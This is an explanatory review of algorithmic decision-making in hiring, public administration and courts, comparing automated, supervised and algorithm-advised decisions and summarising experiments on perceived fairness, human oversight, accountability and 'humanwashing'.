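# Automated decisions and algorithm-advised decisions: perceived fairness and human accountability

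## What it means for an algorithm to decide or to advise

Employers, banks, courts, schools and public agencies use algorithms to judge individual people. An algorithm here is a computer procedure that takes information about a person, such as a CV or a payment history, and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. Some organisations let that output take effect automatically. Others give it to an employee or official, who makes the decision. Algorithms are common in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use them to screen or rank applicants.

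Whether an algorithm decides or advises may affect how fair the decision seems to the person judged and to onlookers, and it affects who can be held to account when the decision is wrong. Lawmakers often rely on a human's final say to settle both issues. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on the subject and observed that many permit government algorithms on the condition that a human oversees them. How much that condition helps depends on what the human does.

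### One application, four arrangements

Suppose Dana applies for an analyst's job at a large company and is rejected a week later. The company could have reached that decision in four ways.

In a human decision, a recruiter reads Dana's CV, compares it with the job description and rejects her without input from an algorithm. He has seen her file, he signs the rejection letter, and he can change his mind until it goes out.

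In an algorithm-advised hiring decision, software processes the application before the recruiter reads it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides the process into parsing (extracting structured data from the CV), representation learning (turning those data into numbers that a computer can compare), scoring, short-listing and the final decision. The score may only measure how closely the CV resembles the job description. Suppose the recruiter receives the file of an applicant, Dana, with a score of 38 out of 100. She is neither advanced nor rejected until he acts. He can advance her despite the score, and he signs the decision.

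A supervised decision reverses the default. The software marks every applicant below 50 for rejection, and the letters go out on Friday unless the recruiter steps in. He can open Dana's file and take her off the list, but he doesn't have to do either. The letter carries his name whether or not he looked at her file. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) treat it as a basic design question whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or needs a positive instruction first.

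In an automated decision, the software scores Dana and sends the rejection before any employee can change it. Nobody at the company sees her file. The letter is signed by "the recruitment team" rather than by a particular person. If Dana complains and a manager reopens her case, the manager is making a second decision, and the first still counts as automated. Some classifications draw this line elsewhere. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts automated lending as a process with a human supervisor if someone can override the result afterwards.

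Dana is the decision subject in all four cases. Some studies do not separate advised from supervised decisions, and the word "hybrid" covers both.

Much of the literature instead describes the human as in, on, over or out of "the loop", but it uses these terms inconsistently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, while a human in the loop approves each decision. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) illustrates "over the loop" with a nurse who reviews the software's finding on every patient before anyone acts on it. Two hospitals could therefore both promise a human over the loop, even though in one of them nobody would look at individual patients' cases. It is safer to ask who has to act before the decision takes effect.

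### When advice works like automation

The four arrangements are points on a scale. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) distinguishes 20 types of decision authority, from a human deciding alone to an AI system deciding alone. The types in between vary in how much each contributes. An organisation's position on the scale depends as much on its habits as on its written procedure.

Suppose the recruiter supervises the software by opening one in 20 rejected files, and he reverses the result in one in ten of the files he opens. He then reverses 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200 of the rejections. The other 199 of every 200 rejected applicants get the same result as they would from a fully automated system. An advised decision can leave Dana with the same chances. If the recruiter has to click "confirm" for every applicant and overrules the software once in 200 rejections, her chances are the same as under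 supervision, even though he has formally decided every case.

In real hiring systems, an algorithm's advice can come close to being a decision. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants through online games. A model scores each applicant's play between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 produces the label "do not recommend". The employer decides whom to interview, so formally the algorithm only advises. But between 2018 and 2022 the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and the researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to a rejection. On average, 41.8% of applications got this label, and for these the recommendation probably determined the outcome.

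Software can also shape the file that the human reads. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters about generative AI. Some used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics. Others passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager, who rarely went back to the transcript. One recruiter could "almost blindly" advance the candidates that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions. Interviews with 22 volunteers cannot establish how common these practices are, but they do show that it is not enough to ask who sees the file, because a recruiter may read all of it and never learn what the software left out.

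Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, gives the name "quasi-automation" to a process that is automated in all but the presence of a human who rubber-stamps the results. He offers seven criteria for recognising it:

- how much time the person has for each case;
- how well qualified they are for the task;
- how much legal liability falls on them if the system fails (a lot of liability suggests that the organisation put them there to absorb it);
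- what support they receive;
- how far they must adapt to the system, when the system should serve them;
- whether they have all the relevant information;
- whether they have the authority to change the result and regularly use it.

On the first criterion, Wagner cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. A guard who also had to assess an algorithm's output would have to do so within the same 12 seconds.

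A recruiter who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be approving its recommendations without checking them, or he may read every file before he looks at the score and work with software that is usually right. To distinguish these cases, one needs to know not only how often he agrees but also what he does when the software is wrong. Those are the cases that would reveal automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions that people may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A high agreement rate is therefore a warning sign, but one needs to know about the recruiter's time, information and training before drawing a conclusion.

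A more formal approach looks at what the human could change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory: a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power simply to stop the program does not count. The researchers then sort systems by their real queries:

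- With none, the human does "trivial monitoring". The recruiter can hold back Dana's rejection letter but cannot put her on the shortlist.
- With exactly one, whose answer is the output, the human performs an "endpoint action". The recruiter receives the ranking and chooses.
- With more than one, there is "involved interaction". The recruiter sets the criteria, looks at a first ranking, tells the software to give more weight to experience, and looks again.

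This scheme can identify some people who cannot change the result even though their job titles suggest they can, but it does not detect people who have that power and rarely use it. The recruiter who confirms 199 of 200 rejections still performs an endpoint action, because his answer could have changed the result each time.

Dana sees only a letter, which may not show whether a human was involved in the decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish actual from apparent human involvement. If software rejects an applicant without the recruiter's involvement but the letter carries his name, a human only appears to be involved. They call this "skeuomorphic humanity" (a skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object). The reverse is "faux automation", in which a hidden worker makes decisions that seem to come from a machine. Wilson and colleagues use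 "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that makes a system look good and leaves out its drawbacks. The term also fits the practice itself, when nominal human review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

### Fairness as a measurement and as a perception

Computer scientists usually assess an algorithm's fairness from its results. Under statistical parity, for instance, an algorithm is fair if it selects the same share of each group. US employment regulators use a looser test of the same type, the four-fifths rule. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

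impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (selection rate of the most selected group)

If the company's software recommends 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. That is below 0.8 and can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Other metrics compare error rates between groups. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, cites a survey of more than 20 definitions of fairness and notes that many are incompatible.

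Researchers measure perceived fairness by describing a decision to people and asking how fair they find it, often on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). If people rate the human decision 5 on average and the automated decision 4, the fairness gap is one point. Perceived fairness need not match the impact ratio. Dana may resent a system with perfect statistical parity, or feel well treated by a recruiter whose decisions would fail the four-fifths rule.

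The measure is also rough, and a half-point difference may not mean the same thing in two studies. Starke and colleagues counted seven studies that relied on a single question and 16 that adapted existing fairness scales, which psychologists had designed for human decision-makers. They found no validated scale for algorithmic decisions that covered the several dimensions of fairness.

Two of those dimensions recur throughout the research. Outcome fairness, which psychologists call distributive fairness, concerns who gets what. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, including whether the process is consistent and whether anyone can revise the decision. Dana may accept that the company hired a better analyst and still object that nobody read her application. Some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" only for the choice of input data, so two studies that use the term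 may have measured different things. Researchers also distinguish informational fairness, which is about explanations, and interpersonal fairness, which is about respectful treatment.

Perceived fairness matters even where better evidence of a system's fairness exists. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, argued that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants see them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, add the practical point that earlier research connects perceived procedural fairness with whether people regard an authority as legitimate and comply with the law. But Dana might give a procedure a high rating because she wrongly believes that someone read her file, and her rating would then reflect that belief more than the procedure itself.

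### Why the procedure matters to people

Social psychologists have given two classic explanations for why Dana might care how the company made its decision, even if she would be rejected either way. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) label them instrumental and relational.

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed the instrumental answer, which is that procedure matters because it affects outcomes. They had legal disputes in mind and, according to Sevier (2019) in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, considered establishing the factual truth one of the main aims of resolving them. The first experiment in this tradition, which Lind (2017) dates to 1974 in *Trust and fairness*, staged disputes in a laboratory and varied how much control the disputants had over the presentation of evidence. The reasoning was roughly that disputants want a good result,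 and although they usually have to leave the decision to a judge, they keep some influence over it if they control what the judge hears.

E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave the relational answer in the late 1980s with their group-value model, which starts from the idea that people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to. As Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) explain it, people judge their standing in a group partly by how its authorities treat them. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, write that people look for neutrality in the decision, trust in the authority's benevolence, and recognition of their own status. Someone who loses a case can therefore still feel valued by the group if the judge was even-handed, well-meaning and respectful.

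The two accounts give Dana different reasons to want a human. If she wants control, she needs someone her evidence can persuade. A recruiter who never departs from the score is of no use to her, and an automated system with a good channel for correcting errors might serve her better. If she wants recognition of her standing, a recruiter who reads her application with care and then agrees with the software still benefits her, even though the result is the same. Software may do well on neutrality, since it applies one rule to everyone, but it has no goodwill for her to trust, and it is doubtful that being processed by it can feel like recognition. A recruiter who rubber-stamps the score gives her neither influence nor real attention, only the impression of them until she finds out. People may well have both motives, and MacCoun (2005) discusses both as explanations of why people want a voice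 in proceedings.

### Responsibility and accountability

A person is responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for this, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of acts done under compulsion or in ignorance. The person must have been able to influence the outcome (the control condition) and must have understood enough of the situation to know what they were doing (the knowledge condition). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies both conditions to automated systems, where attributing responsibility requires tracing the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must adequately understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, and have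 intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

In the advised decision, the recruiter had the power to advance Dana, so he seems to meet the control condition. But suppose the parser misread a date and dropped two years of her experience, and his screen showed only the score of 38. He would not know the score was wrong and would have no easy way to find out. If he instead had the complete file but only ten seconds to review it, he would have the information but could hardly use it. In both versions he has the final say but meets the two conditions only in part.

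Other people influenced the outcome long before Dana applied. Employers that used pymetrics shaped the model mainly by choosing at least 50 current employees as examples of success. The managers who chose those employees affected every later applicant, though they could not have foreseen how the model would assess any particular one. A vendor's engineers understand the model better but know less about the job. Quite possibly, nobody fully meets both conditions for Dana's rejection.

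A person is accountable for a decision if they have to explain it to another person or body, such as a manager, court or regulator, that can question them and impose consequences. An organisation can make someone accountable by naming them in a procedure, but this does not give them knowledge of the decision or control over it. In Wagner's example of border searches, police officers are liable for searches that an algorithm selected and that they could not in practice decline. Conversely, a manager who bought a bad system may bear much of the responsibility for its results but never have to explain them to anyone.

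Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe one way of exploiting this, which they call agency laundering. Someone uses a technology to take an action, which obscures their own moral responsibility and so keeps others from demanding an account of bad results. An automated rejection lets the company blame the software. A recruiter who decides in name only may protect the company even better, because Dana would then blame an identifiable person. Green similarly argues that human oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto the low-level employees who operate it.

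### How researchers gather the evidence

Most research on perceived fairness uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of a decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 people through an online marketplace for paid tasks and randomly assigned each to read about one of four procedures in three settings: police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. In the purely human version, an official analyses the case and decides. In the machine version, the algorithm decides and the official cannot override it. The official has discretion in the other two versions. In one, he always conducts his own analysis; in the other, the decision will "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and he only sometimes checks. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average ratings can be attributed to the wording. The weakness is that participants judge an imaginary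 case with nothing at stake. They also learn whether the official does his own analysis always, sometimes or never, which Dana cannot learn from her letter.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between descriptions that differ in several features at once, such as who decides, how accurate the system is and whether the decision can be appealed. The researcher varies the features at random and uses many choices to estimate how much each feature affects them. This can reveal trade-offs that a single rating would hide, such as how much accuracy people would give up for a human decision-maker. The choices are still hypothetical, and it matters who makes them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that the main earlier conjoint evidence on human and algorithmic deciders came from third parties, and that people react differently when the decision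 is about them.

Some experiments use real payoffs instead of imaginary cases. Participants might do a task for money and then choose whether a person or an algorithm will determine their bonus. These experiments measure what people do, which can differ from what they say. However, the stakes are small, and losing a small bonus is very unlike losing a job. Other experiments ask participants to make decisions about someone else. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people a defendant's pretrial file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to decide. This design can measure how advice changes decisions, though participants may not decide as a judge would.

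Field data come from organisations' everyday operations. The pymetrics records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and they link each person's applications to different employers, which data from a single company cannot do. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters may use or ignore a list of candidates that an algorithm recommends. This allows a comparison of human, algorithmic and hybrid selection within one firm. Such data show who was recommended or selected and can be used for statistical tests such as the four-fifths rule. They rarely show whether anyone opened a particular file, and they do not show how fair the process seemed to applicants.

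## Fairness ratings when officials and judges keep the final say

An official who studies every file has the same formal power as one who signs nearly everything the software recommends. Comparing fairness ratings for the two therefore shows whether people are reassured by the formal power or by the work. Two experimental projects by an overlapping group of legal scholars varied both who has the final say and how much work the human does before deciding. In both projects, giving a human the final say raised fairness ratings, but the results seem to conflict on whether the human's effort matters.

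### Police searches, school places and refugees

The earlier project is the vignette experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in which 1,598 US participants each judged one procedure in three settings. In one setting, a police officer decides whether to order body searches of everyone in a small area of a city, based on the risk of violent assaults there. In another, a school admissions board accepts or rejects an applicant, based on the chance that the applicant will graduate. In the third, a case manager decides where a refugee will live, based on the chance that the refugee will find work there. After each description, participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. They did not learn how any case turned out, and the descriptions gave only a vague account of how the algorithm worked.

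The two advised procedures differed in how often the official also analysed the case in person: always under thorough review, only sometimes under occasional review. The mean ratings for these and for the human and automated decisions were as follows:

| Setting | Human only | Thorough review | Occasional review | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
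| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings, human decisions were rated 4.89 for fairness and automated decisions 4.64, a gap of 0.25 points. Thorough review was rated 0.31 points above the human-only procedure, and occasional review was rated 0.05 points below it.

These differences are small compared with the disagreement among participants, which can be measured by the standard deviation, or how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 points when they calculated how small a difference their experiment could detect. On that assumption, the fairness gap is 0.25 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations, and the advantage of thorough review over human-only decisions is 0.31 ÷ 1.55 = 0.20. The largest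 difference, between thorough review and machine-only decisions, is 0.56 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.36. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the thorough-review group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the machine-only group about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. All four means are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants rated even machine-only decisions as more fair than unfair.

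Every pairwise difference in the pooled data was statistically significant except the one between occasional review and human-only decisions. In their 2022 discussion paper, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach concluded that people perceive these two as "equally fair". In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that people do not perceive them as "differently fair". The caution is justified because people could still perceive human-only decisions as up to 0.26 points fairer than occasional review, which is about the size of the whole fairness gap. This estimate assumes about 400 people in each group and one rating per person, so that the standard error of a difference is 1.55 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.11 points and the margin is about 0.21 either way. Each person gave three ratings, which should narrow the margin somewhat.

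The near-tie is also an average of quite different results. For police searches, occasional review scored 0.23 points above the human officer, but the difference was not significant. For school admissions, occasional review, in which the board mostly followed its software, scored significantly lower than the human board, by 0.29 points. The fairness gap in admissions was 0.45 points, and occasional review closed only 0.16 points of it, a little over a third.

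Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that the human board may be rated highly partly because a group decides rather than a single official. The board interviews the applicant in all four versions, including the one in which the algorithm decides, so contact with people cannot explain the gap in ratings.

For police searches, participants rated the officer and the algorithm almost equally fair, so there was no fairness gap to close. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses of police authority, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have reduced trust in human officers. Their experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, giving a human the final say reassures people only to the extent that they trust that human.

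The participants were online workers who earned $1.50 for a task of about eight minutes. Of these, 63% were men, almost half were between 25 and 34, and nearly four in five had a college or professional degree. Republicans gave higher fairness ratings than Democrats, and men gave higher ratings than women, so a different sample could produce different ratings and perhaps different gaps between them. Participants also said how much they would want each procedure in a case that concerned them personally and in cases that concerned the general public. Their preferences did not seem to differ, but both kinds of case were hypothetical.

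### Why thorough review scored highest

After the fairness question, participants estimated how accurately the official or board would predict the risk or the chance of success, again on a scale from 1 to 7. They expected the most accuracy from thorough review (5.20), followed by occasional review (5.01), human-only decisions (4.90) and machine-only decisions (4.83). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used these answers in a mediation analysis, which divides a procedure's effect on fairness ratings into a part that runs through expected accuracy and a part that does not:

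total effect = direct effect + (effect of the procedure on expected accuracy × effect of expected accuracy on fairness)

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of expected accuracy adds 0.8 points of perceived fairness. Thorough review raises expected accuracy by 0.30 points compared with a human-only decision, so accuracy would account for 0.24 points (0.30 × 0.8) of its 0.31-point fairness advantage. A machine-only decision lowers expected accuracy by only 0.07 points, so accuracy would account for about 0.06 points of the 0.25-point fairness gap and leave 0.19 unexplained.

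The real estimates show the same pattern. Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of the advantage of thorough review, and when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach held expected accuracy constant, the remaining advantage was only marginally significant (p = .063). Holding it constant hardly changed the dislike of machine-only decisions. People seem to like thorough review largely because they expect two analyses to predict better than one. They object to automated decisions mostly for other reasons, which this experiment did not identify.

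Participants expected occasional review to be slightly more accurate than a human-only decision but rated it slightly less fair. With expected accuracy held constant, the estimated effect of occasional review on fairness became clearly negative, though again only marginally significant (p = .067). Perhaps the algorithm's expected accuracy raised the fairness ratings while the official's frequent absence lowered them. If so, the two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving occasional review nearly tied with human-only decisions, and it would be rated less fair wherever people expect the algorithm to be inaccurate.

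The mediation result is weaker evidence than the comparison of means because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach randomly assigned the procedures but could not assign beliefs about accuracy. Participants also answered the fairness question first, so they may have rated a procedure as accurate to be consistent with their fairness rating.

The beliefs may also be mistaken. Participants expected about the same accuracy from the human and the machine, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a long line of research finding that statistical models usually predict better than people. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who used a risk score were more likely to depart from it in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. If the official's own analysis doesn't improve predictions, or makes them worse, then much of the high rating for thorough review rests on an error that the rating can't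 reveal.

### Judges with an algorithm's recommendation

Courts are a harder test for automation because judges do more than predict. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, compared human and AI judges in a consumer refund dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentencing, and called the difference in fairness ratings the "human-AI fairness gap". According to the technology news site Innovation Origins, human judges averaged 4.4 on a 7-point scale and AI judges slightly below 4. The gap, a little over 0.4 points, is larger than the overall gap in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment and close to their gap for school admissions. Hearings and understandable decisions could offset the gap.

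In the robot-court experiments, the human advantage seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether the parties could voice their opinions. This seems inconsistent with the mediation result, in which expected accuracy explained almost none of the dislike of automated decisions. The results may differ because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not ask about thoroughness. A person can believe that an algorithm is right as often as a human and still doubt that it considered everything in the file. The tasks may also matter, since people expect a computer to be competent at estimating where assaults will happen but probably not at choosing a prison sentence.

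The two groups of researchers then studied together whether giving a human judge the final say would remove the gap. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration (in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute). The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. In a seminar of the same title on the project, Hermstrüwer (2026) described a further variation in which the human judge, with or without an algorithm's advice, reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly.

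The court design usefully includes a judge who decides quickly without an algorithm, which makes it possible to compare two equally hurried judges, one with a recommendation and one without. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's human-only official always worked in depth, so their comparison of occasional review with a human-only decision both adds an algorithm and reduces the human's work.

Participants again rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones. The gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal, a pattern Chen and colleagues called "insensitivity to review intensity".

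A smaller online experiment had a similar result. Its 264 participants assessed a legal decision after being told that it came from a human, an AI system, or both together. They rated the AI system's decision as significantly less fair in its procedure and in the way it treated people, and they rated the joint decision much like the human one. This only weakly supports the claim that people see no difference between advised and human decisions. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 members, and a comparison between two such groups would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The advantage of thorough review in the 2023 study was half that size.

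### Reviewing some cases or reviewing every case briefly

In 2023, thorough review by the official scored 0.36 points higher than occasional review, but in 2026 the amount of work the official did apparently made no difference.

Part of this conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Chen and colleagues asked whether a minimal review raises the rating to the level of a human decision. By that standard, occasional review also did fairly well in 2023, recovering 0.20 of the 0.25 points (80%) between machine-only and human-only decisions. The results still disagree on whether people give extra credit for thorough work, which participants did in all three settings in 2023 but not in 2026.

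The descriptions of minimal review also differ in what the human does. In the 2023 experiment, the official "sometimes" analyzed the case, so most decisions rested on the algorithm alone. In the court experiments, the judge looked at the case briefly.

Suppose a court receives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. Judge A picks 20 files at random, studies them in depth and spots 80% of the errors in them. Her files will contain two faulty recommendations on average, so she can expect to correct 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Judge B spends a minute on each of the 100 files and spots only 16% of the errors, so he can expect to correct 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 as well. Both judges correct the same number of errors on average, but Judge A gives no attention to 80 of the people before her.

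Someone who cares only about correct results should rate these judges equally, but someone who thinks a human ought to look at every case would rate Judge A lower. If many people hold the second view, that would explain why participants in 2023 penalised the official who skipped most cases, while participants in 2026 did not penalise the judge who looked at the case quickly. This is probably the best available explanation, but it was proposed after the fact and neither project tested it.

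There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the 2023 descriptions made the contrast very hard to miss, since participants read that the decision would either "never" or "usually" be based on the algorithm alone. The words "thorough" and "brief" contrast less sharply, especially for participants who see only one of them and don't know how long a judge normally takes. Second, the judge's status may have an effect. People may assume that an experienced judge can quickly see what matters, and they may be less generous to a police officer or a school board.

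An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the official and the task the same while varying the share of cases the official opens and the time spent on each. For now, a brief look at the case seems to be enough to raise the average fairness rating of an algorithm-advised judge to that of a judge who decides without an algorithm. But a procedure in which no human looks at most people's cases can still be rated less fair, as it was for school admissions, so the evidence does not show that depth of review is irrelevant.

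### Whom the judge's final say reassures

In the court experiments, the judge's review closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

At an earlier seminar on the project, also titled *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Langenbach (2025) presented one experiment with more than 4,800 observations. Like White participants, Black participants rated robot courts as less fair than human courts, but their gap was significantly smaller. Drawing on both experiments, Hermstrüwer reported that Black participants rated the advised courts as less fair than White participants did.

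These results suggest doubts about both human judges and algorithms. People with less confidence in human judges would probably see a smaller gap in fairness between human and robot courts, much as the participants in 2023 saw no advantage in a human police officer. But if distrust of judges were the only cause, an unaided judge and an advised judge should get about the same rating. Among Black liberals, part of the gap remained after the judge's review, so the algorithm's involvement seems to have lowered their ratings too. They may suspect that the algorithm is biased and that a judge who sees its recommendation will not correct it, an explanation that the ratings fit but cannot confirm.

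Black participants made up 26% of the 2023 sample and gave higher fairness ratings than others across the four procedures taken together. They also expected more accuracy, even from the machine-only procedure, where their mean was 5.34 against 4.68 for everyone else. The difference in fairness ratings shrank considerably once Hermstrüwer and Langenbach held expected accuracy constant. These results don't support the conclusion that Black Americans are generally more sceptical of algorithms in public decisions. The scepticism in the earlier sample may be specific to sentencing and bail, or the online workers in that sample may have been unusual.

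Whatever the cause, an organisation that looked only at the average rating could conclude that a brief human review satisfies everyone and overlook a group that still doubted the procedure.

### What the ratings show about human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn, based on their result, that the risk of human-washing rises if people rate a procedure as fair whenever a judge has the final say and care little about how closely the judge looks. Even nominal oversight may then be enough to win approval for a flawed process.

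Thorough review is expensive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that it saves no human work, because the official carries out a full analysis in every case in addition to using the software. Occasional or brief review saves most of that labour. An agency that wanted good fairness ratings at the lowest cost would look for the least review that still earns ratings as high as those for human decisions. In the court experiments, a brief review was enough. The agency would not need to deceive anyone, since the participants knew that the review was brief.

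Transparency rules that make organisations disclose how little their reviewers do may not prevent human-washing. Participants in the court experiments received this kind of disclosure, and it did not lower their ratings. Disclosing how often reviewers rely on the algorithm alone might work better, because participants in 2023 gave lower ratings when they read that the official usually did so. A company that opens one file in 20 could truthfully say "A recruiter reviews our software's recommendations", so it might have to tell Dana, the rejected job applicant from the earlier example, what share of rejected files its recruiters open.

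However, human-washing requires a flawed algorithmic process and a review that leaves the flaws uncorrected, so a high fairness rating for a briefly reviewed decision does not establish that it has taken place. The 2023 descriptions contained no error rates, no record of how often officials overrode the algorithm and no outcomes, so participants could not know whether the process was any good. It is reasonable to call a brief review fair if the algorithm is accurate and a quick look catches its worst mistakes. A person who does so knows how much work the judge does but may overestimate what that work achieves.

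A direct test would give participants the missing facts. Some would read that the algorithm often misjudges a certain type of case and that the judge corrects most of these errors. Others would read about the same algorithm and a judge who corrects almost none. If both groups rated the procedure equally fair, and fairer than the algorithm alone, the judge's presence would be raising ratings even when the judge corrected few errors. If the first group rated the procedure fairer than the second did, people would be harder to mislead than Chen and colleagues fear.

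The ratings also do not show what people would accept in practice. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach expect full automation to provoke stronger opposition and reduce compliance with the law, but they measured neither. They rely on earlier research that links perceived fairness with compliance. A quarter-point gap between two procedures that both score above the midpoint is weak evidence for this forecast. In response to the concern that the cases were imaginary, they cite evidence that vignette studies can match real behaviour well when they encourage people to compare different attributes. Their participants saw the same procedure three times and never compared it with another, so that evidence only partly supports their method.

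Ratings from people with real cases would help, because a defendant who goes to prison after a two-minute review may judge that review more harshly than an online participant who has nothing to lose. Such ratings are scarce. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in the justice system, focusing on England and Wales. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* quotes the review's finding that evaluations "have not yet measured the outcomes that matter most" to the people the system serves, and lists fairness among the neglected subjects.

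## Why some studies find no gain from adding a human

In the experiments on officials and judges, people rated an algorithmic procedure as fairer when a human had the final say. Other researchers have made the same comparison and got mixed results. Adding a human raised fairness ratings in one experiment on job applications and another on illegal holiday rentals, but made no measurable difference in experiments on online work and on loans. In one recent experiment, a human and an AI system together scored lower than either alone.

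These experiments differ in what the human does, whether participants compare the options side by side, the type of task, and the number of participants. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

### Gains when a human makes the decision

Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine applying for a job that matched their profile. Some read that the hiring manager would screen the CVs, others that an algorithm would pick the applicants to interview "without any intervention from the hiring manager", and the rest that the manager would screen the CVs with an algorithm's help. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average fairness rating was 7.95 for the manager alone, 3.79 for the algorithm alone and 4.97 for the assisted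 manager.

The assisted manager closed only 1.18 points, or 28%, of the 4.16-point fairness gap. One reason may be that the manager chose from the algorithm's list, so the algorithm could have excluded an unusual applicant before the manager saw them. In a separate experiment with 282 participants, Lavanchy and colleagues found that people doubted whether an algorithm could recognise a candidate's unique characteristics. This doubt accounted for 48% of the gap between manager and algorithm, or 31% by a more cautious method. A manager who works from the algorithm's list can do little to address that doubt.

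The figure for the assisted manager comes from one experiment with 249 participants, because the paper's other three experiments compared only two conditions, a manager and an algorithm. The researchers excluded another 160 people who failed attention checks, but the results were similar with everyone included.

The holiday-rental research is more informative about why a human helps. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to tourists and showed them Amsterdam's plan to use an AI system in investigating reports of illegal rentals. Most welcomed the system as a way to sort through reports, but eight of them also wanted civil servants to correct its errors.

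The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 other participants. In the automated version, the system evaluated a reported property and its output triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the advised version, a civil servant evaluated the output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated the advised version 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The experiment did not include a version in which a civil servant worked without the system, so it is unclear how much of the fairness gap this gain would have closed.

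Before they rated fairness, participants assessed the decision-maker on three qualities that psychologists use to describe trustworthiness:

- ability, meaning the skills that the task requires;
- benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person concerned;
- integrity, meaning adherence to acceptable principles.

Adding the civil servant raised ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so people still did not see the advised version as well-meaning. When Yurrita and colleagues used all three ratings to predict fairness, each extra point of ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63 more. Benevolence made no significant difference once ability and integrity were in the model.

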